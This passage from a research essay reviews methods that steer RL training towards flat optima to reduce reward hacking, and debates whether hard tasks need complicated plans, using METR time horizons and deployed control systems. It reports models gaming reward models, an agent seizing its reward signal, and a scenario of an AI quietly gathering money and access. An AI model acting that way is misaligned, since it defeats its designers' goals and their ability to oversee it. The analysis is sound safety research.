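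After training, "Nietzsche" appeared in 85% of the ordinary models' outputs and 26% of the outputs from models trained with the new method. Some of that 26% may not be due to the hack, since Nietzsche is an obvious name to mention after that phrase. When the experimenter removed the bonus from the reward, the two groups' scores differed by 0.002, within the margin of error of 0.025. So the new method didn't measurably reduce quality, but by this measure neither did the hack, because the rating program doesn't penalize repetition. The post acknowledges that human readers would mind the repetition.

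Training took between 1.5 and 2.4 times as long as ordinary RLHF. Towards the end of training, the new method's models began to earn rewards above 0.5, which they could only do by using the bonus word. The method may therefore have delayed the hack more than it prevented it. One commenter objected that the test suited the method too well, because the method penalises one word at a time and the flaw consisted of one word.

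The post also tests whether hacking models sit at sharp optima. The experimenter trained ten models on a flawed reward and ten on a sound one, then shifted their weights in the direction where the reward curves most steeply. Small shifts affected both groups similarly. Larger shifts showed that the hacking models sat on a tall peak in the reward and the others on low hills. The difference was largest when the experimenter shifted only the last layer, which produces the word probabilities. However, the flawed reward in this test added a bonus for every repetition, without limit, which may have made the peak taller.

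### Penalising the slope

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn the idea into a general method that doesn't look for suspicious words. They distinguish the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the proxy reward that training uses in its place. Their method maximises

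$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $J(\phi)$ is the average proxy reward of a policy with weights $\phi$, $\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|$ is the slope of that reward in its steepest direction, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The slope is zero at the exact top of any peak, sharp or flat. But training uses random samples, so the weights keep moving around near the top. The slope a short step from the top is steeper on a sharp peak than on a flat one, so the penalty makes training less likely to settle on sharp peaks.

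To apply the penalty cheaply, Ackermann and colleagues calculate the gradient $g_1$ of the loss (the negative of the reward), move the weights a tiny distance along it, and calculate the gradient again there, which gives $g_2$. The model then updates its real weights using

$$g_1 + \gamma\,\frac{g_2 - g_1}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the trial step. In the experiments on mathematics, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.001, so the formula reduces to $g_2$. In effect, the method works out how to improve a slightly worse version of the model and applies that correction to the real one. An older method called sharpness-aware minimisation works in much the same way.

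The extra calculation raises the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the answers the model learns from takes 7.4 seconds, so total training time grows by only about 1%.

### From a flat optimum to an accurate reward

Ackermann and colleagues argue in three steps that flat optima keep the proxy reward accurate:

1. Penalising the slope leads training to flat optima, where small changes in the weights barely lower the proxy reward.
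2. Changing the weights slightly also changes the actions slightly. At a flat optimum, similar actions should therefore rarely get very different proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually from one action to the next, two nearly identical actions deserve nearly identical rewards. When the proxy gives them very different ones, it must be wrong about at least one of them.

The third step comes with a formula. The proxy's excess error, meaning how much worse it predicts people's preferences than the true reward would, is at least

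$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P$$

*P* is the chance that two of the policy's answers lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but have proxy rewards more than *K* apart. Their true rewards can differ by at most $L\delta$. The function $\sigma$ converts a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers the better answer. If *K* is 2 and $L\delta$ is 0.1, the proxy implies that people will prefer one answer at least 88% of the time, but the true figure is at most about 52%. A flat optimum makes such pairs rarer, which lowers *P*.

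The formula gives only a minimum for the error, so it shows that a proxy with sharp peaks in the wrong places is inaccurate, but not that a proxy without them is accurate. For example, a reward model might give slightly more reward for every extra sentence. Similar answers would get similar scores, but training would gradually fill the answers with padding. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule out flat but wrong optima, and that the penalty could steer training towards one, though they did not see this happen in their experiments.

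The proof also assumes continuous actions, such as motor forces, to which the policy adds a fixed amount of randomness. Language models choose separate words, and it isn't obvious how to measure the distance between two answers. Ackermann and colleagues suggest comparing meanings, perhaps using the model's internal activity. Mathematics would still be difficult, because "x = 12" and "x = 13" are almost the same answer but only one can be right.

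### Comparison with the usual penalty

The usual protection against reward hacking is to penalize the model being trained for drifting from the starting model. Researchers call this the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty helps because the reward model learns from the starting model's answers, so it is most reliable for similar ones. But the penalty also limits how much the model being trained can learn, and some developers have dropped it for tasks where fixed rules can check the answers.

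Ackermann and colleagues compared the two penalties on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. For the instruction tasks, the table shows the percentage of answers that another AI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, rated above a reference answer. For the mathematics tasks, it shows the percentage of school word problems answered correctly.

| Task and model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Slope penalty |
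|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics marked by rules, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics marked by rules, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Mathematics marked by AI, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
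| Mathematics marked by AI, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The last row shows the clearest case of hacking. Without a penalty, the larger student's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, even though the small language model that marked its answers was given the correct solutions. Ackermann and colleagues saw the smaller student fool the marking model with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the slope rose as the hacking began. The slope penalty prevented the collapse, although the larger student still learned less than it did when rules marked its answers.

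The slope penalty beat the KL penalty in every row. The comparison is fairest for the instruction tasks, where the researchers tuned the strength of both penalties. They tuned neither for the mathematics tasks, so a better-chosen KL penalty might have narrowed the gap there.

The same paper also describes a subtler kind of hacking on a harder set of mathematics problems. Without a penalty, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% after the first 250 training steps, while accuracy on the easiest rose slightly. With the slope penalty, accuracy rose on both. Calling this reward hacking seems a stretch, since the designers did want correct answers to easy questions.

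Ackermann and colleagues found more direct support for the theory in an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, which used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. They applied a KL penalty but regularly reset its reference point to the current model. After each reset, the slope jumped, then declined as training continued. The sharpness of the optimum and the error of the reward model declined with it, as the theory predicts. With resets, a model with 1 billion parameters produced the preferred summary 78% of the time, compared with 62% under a fixed KL penalty. But for the largest Qwen model in this test, resets made no real difference.

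Other researchers apply the idea to the reward itself. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, train image generators on the lowest score a picture would get after a tiny change, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel values can't raise the score. When they trained one generator in the ordinary way, its pictures did worse on two other measures of human preference as its reward became sharper (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). Those measures were also reward models and may share some of the same flaws, though a small study with 17 people supported the results. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give less weight to an answer if a small change in the reward model would make training discourage it rather than encourage it.

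### Flat optima in simulated robots

The link between reward that is flat in a policy's weights and reward that is flat in its actions comes from robotics. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with and without sharpness-aware minimisation. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal beyond two obstacles separated by a narrow gap. The ordinary policy took the shortest route, through the gap, where a small error causes a collision. The policy trained for flatness kept a safer distance from the obstacles.

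They then trained three simulated robots and added random errors to their actions. The table gives average returns with and without these errors, and the largest curvature of the reward around each policy's weights.

| Robot | Training | Return without errors | Return with errors | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Ordinary | 4,758 | 1,469 | 15,193 |
| HalfCheetah | For flatness | 6,523 | 4,949 | 276 |
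| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,217 | 1,467 | 131 |
| Hopper | For flatness | 3,766 | 2,312 | 81 |
| Walker2d | Ordinary | 4,883 | 607 | 7,240 |
| Walker2d | For flatness | 5,129 | 2,033 | 272 |

The flatter policies kept a larger share of their return on all three robots. They were also more robust to some changes to the robot's body. When Lee and Yoon made Walker2d's torso 20% heavier, the ordinary policy's return fell from 4,957 to 782, while the flatter policy's stayed above 5,200. Both kinds of policy were networks of the same design, so the gain in reliability didn't come from having fewer weights. This supports the view that simplicity is a proxy for some other property.

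Their theorem is weaker than these results. It shows that a policy at a flat optimum tolerates errors in its actions, but it gives only an upper limit on the size of those errors, so it doesn't guarantee any particular amount of tolerance.

The robot experiments also provide little evidence about reward hacking. When Lee and Yoon trained policies with random noise in the rewards, the flatter HalfCheetah policy lost 8% of its return, while the ordinary one lost 23%. But random noise averages out over many episodes, whereas an exploitable flaw increases the agent's reward every time the agent uses it. A policy can also tolerate errors while pursuing the wrong goal, like the CoinRun agents that skilfully ran past the coin.

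### A loophole that flatness only delayed

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole planted in the prompts, and measured the true reward by testing the model on problems without the loophole.

| Method | Best true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
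|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Slope penalty | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Deng and colleagues' method | 0.52–0.54 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.51–0.53 |

Both methods that favour flat optima slowed the hack but didn't stop it. Deng and colleagues' own method first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which the weights change. During reinforcement learning, it lets the weights change only in those directions. The designers therefore need examples they know are free of the loophole. The paper is a preliminary study of one model and one loophole, and a stronger slope penalty might have delayed the hack longer. Even so, it shows that Ackermann and colleagues' method may not work as well on other flaws.

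Evolution strategies are another way to find flat optima. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) make 30 copies of a language model, add random noise to the weights of each, and move the original towards the copies that earn the most reward. The search can move towards an optimum only if nearby weights also earn high rewards. When the researchers rewarded a model only for giving short answers, ordinary reinforcement learning with little or no KL penalty sometimes produced nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies earned similar or higher rewards without producing nonsense.

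Qiu and colleagues suggest that the solutions near a hacked one are rarely good, but they say they have no direct evidence for this explanation yet. Their models stayed closer to the starting model than the models that hacked did. In the 2024 experiment, the less Nietzsche-obsessed models also stayed closer to their starting model. This could account for some of the benefit in both cases.

In the discussion of *Replacing RL w Parameter Based Evolutionary Strategies*, a LessWrong post about this work, one commenter doubted that hacks are generally more brittle than other strategies. A strategy is a hack because the designers didn't want it, and neither the model nor the reward function contains that information, so there is no obvious reason for all hacks to have the same geometry. Many hacks may still be sharp in practice, but the commenter's argument is a reason to test each new kind of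 flaw separately.

### Short hacks can be sharp or flat

*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* gives an example in which an agent takes over its reward signal in five actions. The sequence is short, but the optimum is sharp, because an agent that gets only four of the actions right doesn't control the signal. The designers still set its reward, and they have little reason to reward a partial takeover.

A large enough reward can outweigh this risk. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 100 and successfully seizing the reward signal yields 1,000. At the 59% success rate calculated earlier, attempting the takeover still yields 590 on average. Averaging the reward over small mistakes, as another commenter proposed, would therefore not be enough unless the designers also capped the reward. The slope penalty works better against large rewards because it depends on the square of the slope, so multiplying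 every reward by ten makes the penalty a hundred times as large.

But an agent can also make the plan flatter by giving each of its actions a higher probability. Suppose the probability of taking the right action at each step is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where training adjusts $\theta$. At $\theta = 2.2$, each action is right 90% of the time, and lowering $\theta$ by 0.5 cuts the chance of completing all five from 59% to 43%. At $\theta = 7$, the same change cuts it only from 99.5% to 99.3%. One wrong action would still ruin the plan, but small changes to the weights are now unlikely to cause one. The slope penalty therefore discourages an agent from learning the takeover but does little once the agent has learned it. Ackermann and colleagues exclude this case from their theory by assuming a fixed amount of randomness, whereas a language model can give its next word a probability close to 1.

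A more capable agent can also recover from mistakes. A commenter illustrates this with a pilot who earns 100 for landing on an aircraft carrier, loses 1,000 for crashing, and gets 0 for ejecting and letting the plane fall safely into the sea. Landing is worth trying only if it succeeds more than about 91% of the time. For a pilot who needs ten seconds to react, landing is a sharp policy because any late error is fatal. Landing becomes a flat policy if the pilot can react in a tenth of a second and correct the error. A capable agent could likewise make taking over the reward signal a flat policy by correcting its own errors. A penalty on sharpness could also discourage a policy the designers want, since it would encourage the slower pilot to eject instead of landing.

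Some hacks are flat optima even for an agent with no special skill. The cloth that the cleaning robot puts over its camera works at almost any angle, and the robot can put it back if it slips off, so a penalty on sharpness would hardly discourage this hack.

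## Whether hard tasks require complicated plans

We lose little by avoiding complicated plans if they rarely work better than simple ones. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argued in 2022 that complicated plans rarely do work better outside games. They were responding to the fear that AI systems could take control from people by making long-term plans too clever for anyone to understand. They expect AI to surpass people at programming, design and much of science, but doubt that long-term strategy will be among its main strengths.

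### Diminishing returns to foresight

Barak and Edelman compare strategy with weather forecasting. A detailed computer model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule does, but its advantage shrinks with each day further ahead, until no forecast can beat the seasonal average. More skill helps so little because errors compound. If errors double every day and a forecast becomes useless once its initial error has grown a thousandfold, the forecast lasts about ten days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would add only about ten more.

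Companies and countries may be just as hard to predict, since their future depends on many people who react to one another. To show what this means for AI, Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using it to run a company. An AI adviser recommends a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains how it will improve something people can measure, such as market share. People then decide and check the result. An AI chief executive instead follows a strategy that has no short explanation and brings benefits only at the end, so the company's board would have to follow it blindly. In chess, similarly, the only justification for sacrificing a queen may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work in the real world. They therefore think that a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers could compete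 with one run entirely by AI.

Long-term strategy was also expected to be hard to learn. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent gets through 100 steps in only 0.6% of attempts. If it is rewarded only at the end, it learns almost nothing from the other attempts.

Barak and Edelman's evidence about people is weaker. In Swedish army tests, future doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and future chief executives of large companies 0.85. They infer that this kind of ability helps less with long-range decisions. But future chief executives of the smallest companies in the table scored only about 0.4 above the mean, and those of medium-sized ones 0.6. If larger companies need more long-term strategy, these figures are evidence that ability helps with it.

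### Replies

One reader commented that an AI system needs only one elaborate strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does. This is logically correct, but the system would also have to recognise the right strategy before committing to it, which is difficult in an unpredictable world.

Another reader objected that scientists and engineers do make long-term plans, while many companies plan only for the next quarter. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry, well before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. The example counts against Barak and Edelman's division of jobs into long-term and short-term, but not against their main argument. Mathematical facts don't change while someone works on a proof, so a long plan in mathematics is less likely to go out of date.

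A more worrying reply is that a long-term goal doesn't require an elaborate plan. "Stay solvent, hire good people and keep your options open" is a simple strategy that can serve a company for decades. An AI system with a harmful goal could likewise collect money and access whenever it had the chance and adjust to whatever happened, so unpredictability would hardly hinder it. Barak and Edelman could answer that people with AI advisers can pursue simple strategies too, but those strategies would protect them only if they noticed the system's behaviour and reacted in time.

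### Tasks that take a person 27 hours

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it should complete half the time. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, and the model is usually several times faster. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

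These results don't contradict Barak and Edelman's main claim, because Barak and Edelman count writing software to a given specification as a short-term goal and use "long-term" for strategies that take years. If the doubling continued at the same rate, models would reach 2,000-hour tasks, about one working year, in roughly 22 months. Tasks of that length would test the claim much better.

Their view of training has held up less well. They wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but it has since driven large gains in programming and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A computer can check the answers in those fields, so the gains do fit their expectation that AI would be most useful for work people can judge on its own merits.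 Models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier.

Horizons on real work also seem to be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark figures are uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

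A model could complete a 27-hour task by making a complicated plan or by taking many simple steps and correcting its mistakes. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, the model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. If it learns to notice and repair nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 ruins the task, and it has an even chance of completing 693 steps, ten times as many, without planning any further ahead.

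METR's description of a typical long task fits this account. In it, someone debugs a complex system, and each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to a person who remembers what they have already tried. The work takes memory and correction, but nobody could plan all of it in advance. METR also excludes tasks that divide easily into independent parts, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task.

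But correcting more mistakes can't explain everything. METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused the failures, most tasks of similar length would have had mixed results. The tasks that GPT-5 always failed must have required something it couldn't do, perhaps a kind of planning or perhaps only a piece of knowledge. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, so having more steps doesn't seem to make a task much harder over that range.

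### A shop that needs only two numbers

For some problems, mathematicians have proved that a very simple policy is the best possible. Suppose a shop sells one, two or three units of a product each day, with equal probability. A delivery of any size costs €12 and arrives before the shop opens the next morning. Each unit left at closing time costs €1 to store overnight, and each unit that a customer has to wait for costs €10 in discounts. Every evening, the owner decides how many units to order.

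The owner doesn't need a plan for every possible sequence of sales over 30 days. Such a plan would have 3³⁰ branches, or about 206 trillion. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf proved, for a broad class of such problems, that the best policy has the form "when stock falls below *s*, order up to *S*". For this shop, *s* is 2 and *S* is 8. If the shop opens with eight units and sells three, two and two over three days, one unit is left. That is below two, so the owner orders seven.

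The table shows the average daily cost of this rule and some alternatives. It leaves out the price of the product, because the shop eventually has to buy every unit it sells.

| Order when stock is | Order up to | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 3 | €13.00 |
| Below 3 | 8 | €7.41 |
| Below 2 | 6 | €7.13 |
| Below 2 | 8 | €6.91 |
| Below 2 | 10 | €7.17 |
| Below 1 | 8 | €7.26 |

Under the rule in the top row, the owner orders every evening and spends most of the money on deliveries. Under the best rule, the owner occasionally runs slightly short, because this costs less than more frequent deliveries. Getting the numbers slightly wrong also costs little, since ordering up to six or ten units is only about 4% more expensive than ordering up to eight.

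Two numbers are enough because the current stock captures everything about the past that matters for the next decision. The owner doesn't need to predict tomorrow's sales exactly, since the rule responds to them after they happen. A more elaborate plan would do no better, even though the problem is uncertain and continues indefinitely.

### Simple rules of movement, complicated best policy

*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) presents a task whose environment follows a short formula, but for which a good policy can require an enormous network. The state is a single number between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent chooses between two actions and receives a reward of 1 if the number is at least one half.

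The task is easiest to follow in binary, where 0.1 means one half, 0.01 a quarter, and so on. The agent earns the reward whenever the first digit after the point is 1. At each step, the environment deletes that digit and moves the others one place to the left. The agent can either leave the result alone or take a small penalty to add $2^{-H}$ to it, where *H* is a whole number that sets how far ahead the agent has to look.

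Suppose *H* = 4 and the state is 0.01100 in binary. The next state is 0.1100 if the agent does nothing and 0.1101 if it adds $2^{-4}$, which is 0.0001 in binary. The extra 1 moves left with each step and earns a reward when it reaches the first place. The best policy is therefore to add when digit *H* + 1, here the fifth, is 0 and to do nothing when it is 1.

That digit changes every time the state increases by $2^{-(H+1)}$, so the best action switches back and forth across the range. This divides the range into 32 intervals when *H* = 4 and about 2.1 million when *H* = 20. Dong and colleagues prove that even to earn 92% of the best return, a policy built from straight-line pieces needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with *H*. A network with a fixed number of layers would therefore need exponentially many units.

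Yet the best policy can be written as a single line of Python, `int(s * 2**(H+1)) % 2 == 0`, which is true when the agent should add. Like the odd-or-even rule discussed earlier, it takes a long decision tree but only a short program. Dong and colleagues' theorem therefore shows that a task with simple dynamics can need a very large shallow network, but it doesn't show that the policy needs a long description.

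The task also depends on perfect measurement. If the agent can read the state to only three decimal places, it knows about ten binary digits. With *H* = 20 it needs the twenty-first digit, so it can only guess. The environment doubles any error in the agent's knowledge at every step, as in the weather example. The policy is complicated because the agent must use tiny details of the state, and a little uncertainty makes those details useless. In this respect the construction supports Barak and Edelman.

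An agent that can predict the next states can use a smaller network. It simulates every sequence of *k* actions and uses the network only to evaluate the states it would reach. Each step of lookahead halves the number of pieces the network needs. With *H* = 20, ten steps of lookahead simplify the stored rule from about 2.1 million pieces to 2,048, but they make planning more complicated, because the agent has to compare about a thousand sequences before every action.

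To find out whether such tasks are common, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with a similar one-number state and dynamics of at most four straight pieces. Only 8.6% had a best policy with more than 100 pieces. Among environments generated with larger fluctuations, 68.7% had a best policy with more than 1,000 pieces. In one environment, the best policy had 765 pieces, and a network with 16,384 units didn't find a nearly optimal policy after a million episodes. Adding three steps of lookahead solved the problem. A network of that width can represent 765 pieces, so it probably failed partly because training was difficult.

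Dong and colleagues then looked for the same gap in more realistic tasks, including a simulated humanoid and a robot hand that turns a cube. The humanoid learned much better with four steps of lookahead. But they found no realistic task where a large enough network needed lookahead to reach the best known performance. Their construction proves that such tasks can exist, but they had no evidence that robots encounter them.

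### How far ahead an agent has to look

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured how much foresight common test tasks require. They collected 155 environments from Atari games, other video games and grid puzzles. The environments have no randomness, and the episodes were short enough (10 to 200 steps) for a computer to list every possible state, in some cases tens of millions.

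They then considered an agent that looks only one step ahead. For each action, it estimates the average return from taking that action now and acting at random for the rest of the episode. It then picks the action with the highest estimate. This can work well, even though it seems a poor way to judge a move. In a maze, for example, an agent wandering at random gets out more often if it starts nearer the exit, so the estimates favour moving towards the exit.

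In 104 of the 155 environments, this agent's policy was the best possible. PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, found the best policy in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. The tasks that reinforcement learning can solve therefore tend to be ones where one step of lookahead is enough.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a measure called the effective horizon. Suppose the agent tries every sequence of *k* actions and then plays the rest of the episode at random *m* times for each sequence. If there are *A* actions to choose from, the effective horizon is the smallest value of

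$$k + \log_A m$$

that gives the agent at least an even chance of finding the best policy. With three actions, one step of lookahead and nine random trials per action, it is 1 + log₃ 9 = 3. The number of training steps required is about $T^2 A^H$, where *T* is the length of an episode and *H* is now the effective horizon. For 50-step episodes this is 50² × 3³ = 67,500. Trying sequences of 50 actions blindly could take more than 10²⁵ steps.

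A delayed reward doesn't necessarily make the effective horizon long. Suppose each correct action earns a point but the agent receives all its points at the end. Random play still earns a slightly higher total on average after a correct action than after a wrong one, so the agent can learn which action is better. The effective horizon becomes as long as the episode when only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, because random play almost never completes that sequence.

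The effective horizon was a better predictor of how quickly PPO learned than earlier measures were, with a rank correlation of 0.81. A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the idea to environments that involve chance. An algorithm based on limited lookahead performed about as similarly to two standard methods as they did to each other, but it failed in some environments where they succeeded.

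The effective horizon measures how hard a policy is to find, not how long the policy is. Mountain Car, for example, can be solved with a one-line policy but probably has a long effective horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues studied environments without chance, where an agent can succeed by memorising a list of actions, so their results don't show whether an agent could succeed with a short rule in a less predictable environment.

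### What deep search adds

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested planning more directly by removing parts of it from MuZero, a DeepMind program. MuZero learns to predict the consequences of its actions and searches through imagined sequences of actions before it acts. During training, it also uses the search results to improve its network. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks: playing three video games (some similar to Pac-Man), controlling three simulated bodies, solving Sokoban puzzles and playing Go on a 9 × 9 board.

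The table shows the median score across tasks, where 0% is an untrained network and 100% is the full program.

| Where the program uses deep search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To improve the network during training | 68.5% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

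Search helped much more during training than afterwards. By the end of training, the network had learned most of what search contributed and could act well without it. This resembles distillation with search as the teacher, except that the student is still a large network.

The search didn't have to be deep, either. When Hamrick and colleagues limited it to two steps during training, performance hardly changed on most tasks and remained reasonable even on Sokoban and Go. The network estimates the value of the position at the end of each simulated sequence, so a two-step search can still account for distant consequences if those estimates are accurate.

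More search after training sometimes hurt performance. When MuZero imagined 625 sequences per move, instead of the 50 or fewer normally used on these tasks, the median score fell by 4.7 percentage points. MuZero predicts the future imperfectly, and its errors probably build up over longer sequences. When Hamrick and colleagues gave it a perfect simulator instead, extra search typically added only about 2 points. Search also helped agents little in unfamiliar mazes, and training on similar mazes worked much better.

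These experiments show that an agent can often do without an explicit search procedure, but they don't rule out that it needs to plan. The Sokoban network described earlier had learned to plan internally, and MuZero's network may do something similar. Hamrick and colleagues also suspect that many standard tasks require too little reasoning to test planning well.

### Networks with a thousand layers

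Most networks for controlling simulated bodies have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks with up to 1,024 layers. The agents received no examples and no reward designed for each task. The agents explored, learned which actions tend to lead to which later states, and then had to reach the goals they were given. Each agent's score was the number of steps, out of 1,000, that it spent near its goal.

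Deeper networks scored two to five times as high as four-layer networks on tasks with a robot arm, more than 20 times as high in some long mazes, and more than 50 times as high on tasks with a simulated humanoid. Performance often improved in jumps as layers were added. The humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal with four layers, but walked upright with 16. In a maze with a wall in the way, a 256-layer network learned to fold the humanoid's body forward and vault over it.

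This is the best evidence here that some behaviour needs a complicated policy, and it fits Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power work best. But depth mattered more than the number of parameters. An eight-layer network with 256 units per layer outperformed four-layer networks with up to 2,048 units per layer on all three tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them. The widest of these had about 35 million parameters, whereas even a 32-layer network with 256 units per layer has about 2 million. Each layer works on the results of the previous one, so a deeper network can do more steps of calculation before each action. The policy may need those steps to coordinate a body or work out a route.

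Some of the depth may be needed only for learning. Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of network, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how likely they are to lead to the goal. Engineers can discard the critic after training. Deepening the critic helped more than deepening the actor on an easy robot-arm task, but the actor's depth mattered more in a large maze, and the humanoid needed both. On the humanoid mazes, an older training method called SAC learned faster at first, though the deep networks eventually reached about the same score. A shallow network might therefore manage some of these tasks with better training.

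### Features that call for complexity

A task is more likely to need a long plan if the agent can predict what its actions will lead to and can't easily undo them. Of Hamrick and colleagues' eight tasks, only Go and Acrobot benefited strongly from search after training. The rules of Go never change, and a stone stays where the player puts it unless the opponent captures it. The opponent also looks for the most damaging reply, so a move that is good against most replies can still lose the game. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing up a two-part arm and gets a reward only when the arm is near upright. A badly timed push can waste the swing that would have taken the arm there.

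Long delays between an action and its effect can make a policy longer, because the agent has to keep track of more. If deliveries to the shop take several days and customers who find the shelf empty go elsewhere, the best order can depend on how many units will arrive on each of the coming days, not just on total stock. With up to eight units due on each of five days, there are 9⁵ = 59,049 possible delivery schedules for every level of stock on the shelf. A two-number rule may still work well but is no longer guaranteed to be best.

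A body with many moving parts also seems to need a more complicated policy, even when the route is obvious. Walking in a straight line to a visible goal takes almost no planning, but a humanoid still has to coordinate its joints at every step to stay upright. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of depth and width, depth helped most with the humanoid (which observes 268 numbers), less with a four-legged robot in a maze (29), and least with the robot arm (17). These are only three tasks, but Kohler and colleagues' distilled policies followed the same pattern.

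## What deployed control systems show

Engineers already use both short policies and some very complicated ones for valuable work. Video services use policies to choose picture quality, Google uses them to place jobs on computers, and aviation authorities use them to keep aircraft apart. In a few cases, engineers have published comparisons of a short policy with a complicated one, sometimes on real users. These comparisons matter because a policy's advantage in a simulator may not carry over to real use.

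### Live television at Stanford

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of about two seconds and stores each chunk in several versions of different quality. A policy picks which version of each chunk to send. The viewer's player keeps a buffer of chunks that have arrived but not yet played, and the video stalls if the buffer runs empty. Sharper versions are larger and take longer to arrive, and nobody knows exactly how fast the connection will be over the next few seconds.

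Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, describe Puffer, a public website at Stanford that streams live television and assigns each visit at random to one of several policies. Viewers don't know which one they have. Between January 2019 and February 2020, Puffer streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users. The main experiment took up about eight months of that period and compared five policies:

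- The buffer rule looks at how much video is in the buffer. The fuller the buffer, the larger the chunk it allows, and it sends the best-looking version within that limit.
- A planner forecasts the connection speed from the last five chunks, works out the best versions for the next few chunks, sends the first of them and then plans again.
- A cautious planner does the same but allows for errors in its forecast.
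- Pensieve is a neural policy that learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using recorded connection speeds.
- Fugu uses the same method of planning, but a neural network makes its forecasts. The network learns from Puffer's own viewers.

The table gives the results. Picture quality is a standard measure, in decibels, of how closely the compressed picture resembles the original.

| Policy | Time stalled | Picture quality | Variation in quality |
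|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 |
| Planner | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 |
| Buffer rule | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| Cautious planner | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 |

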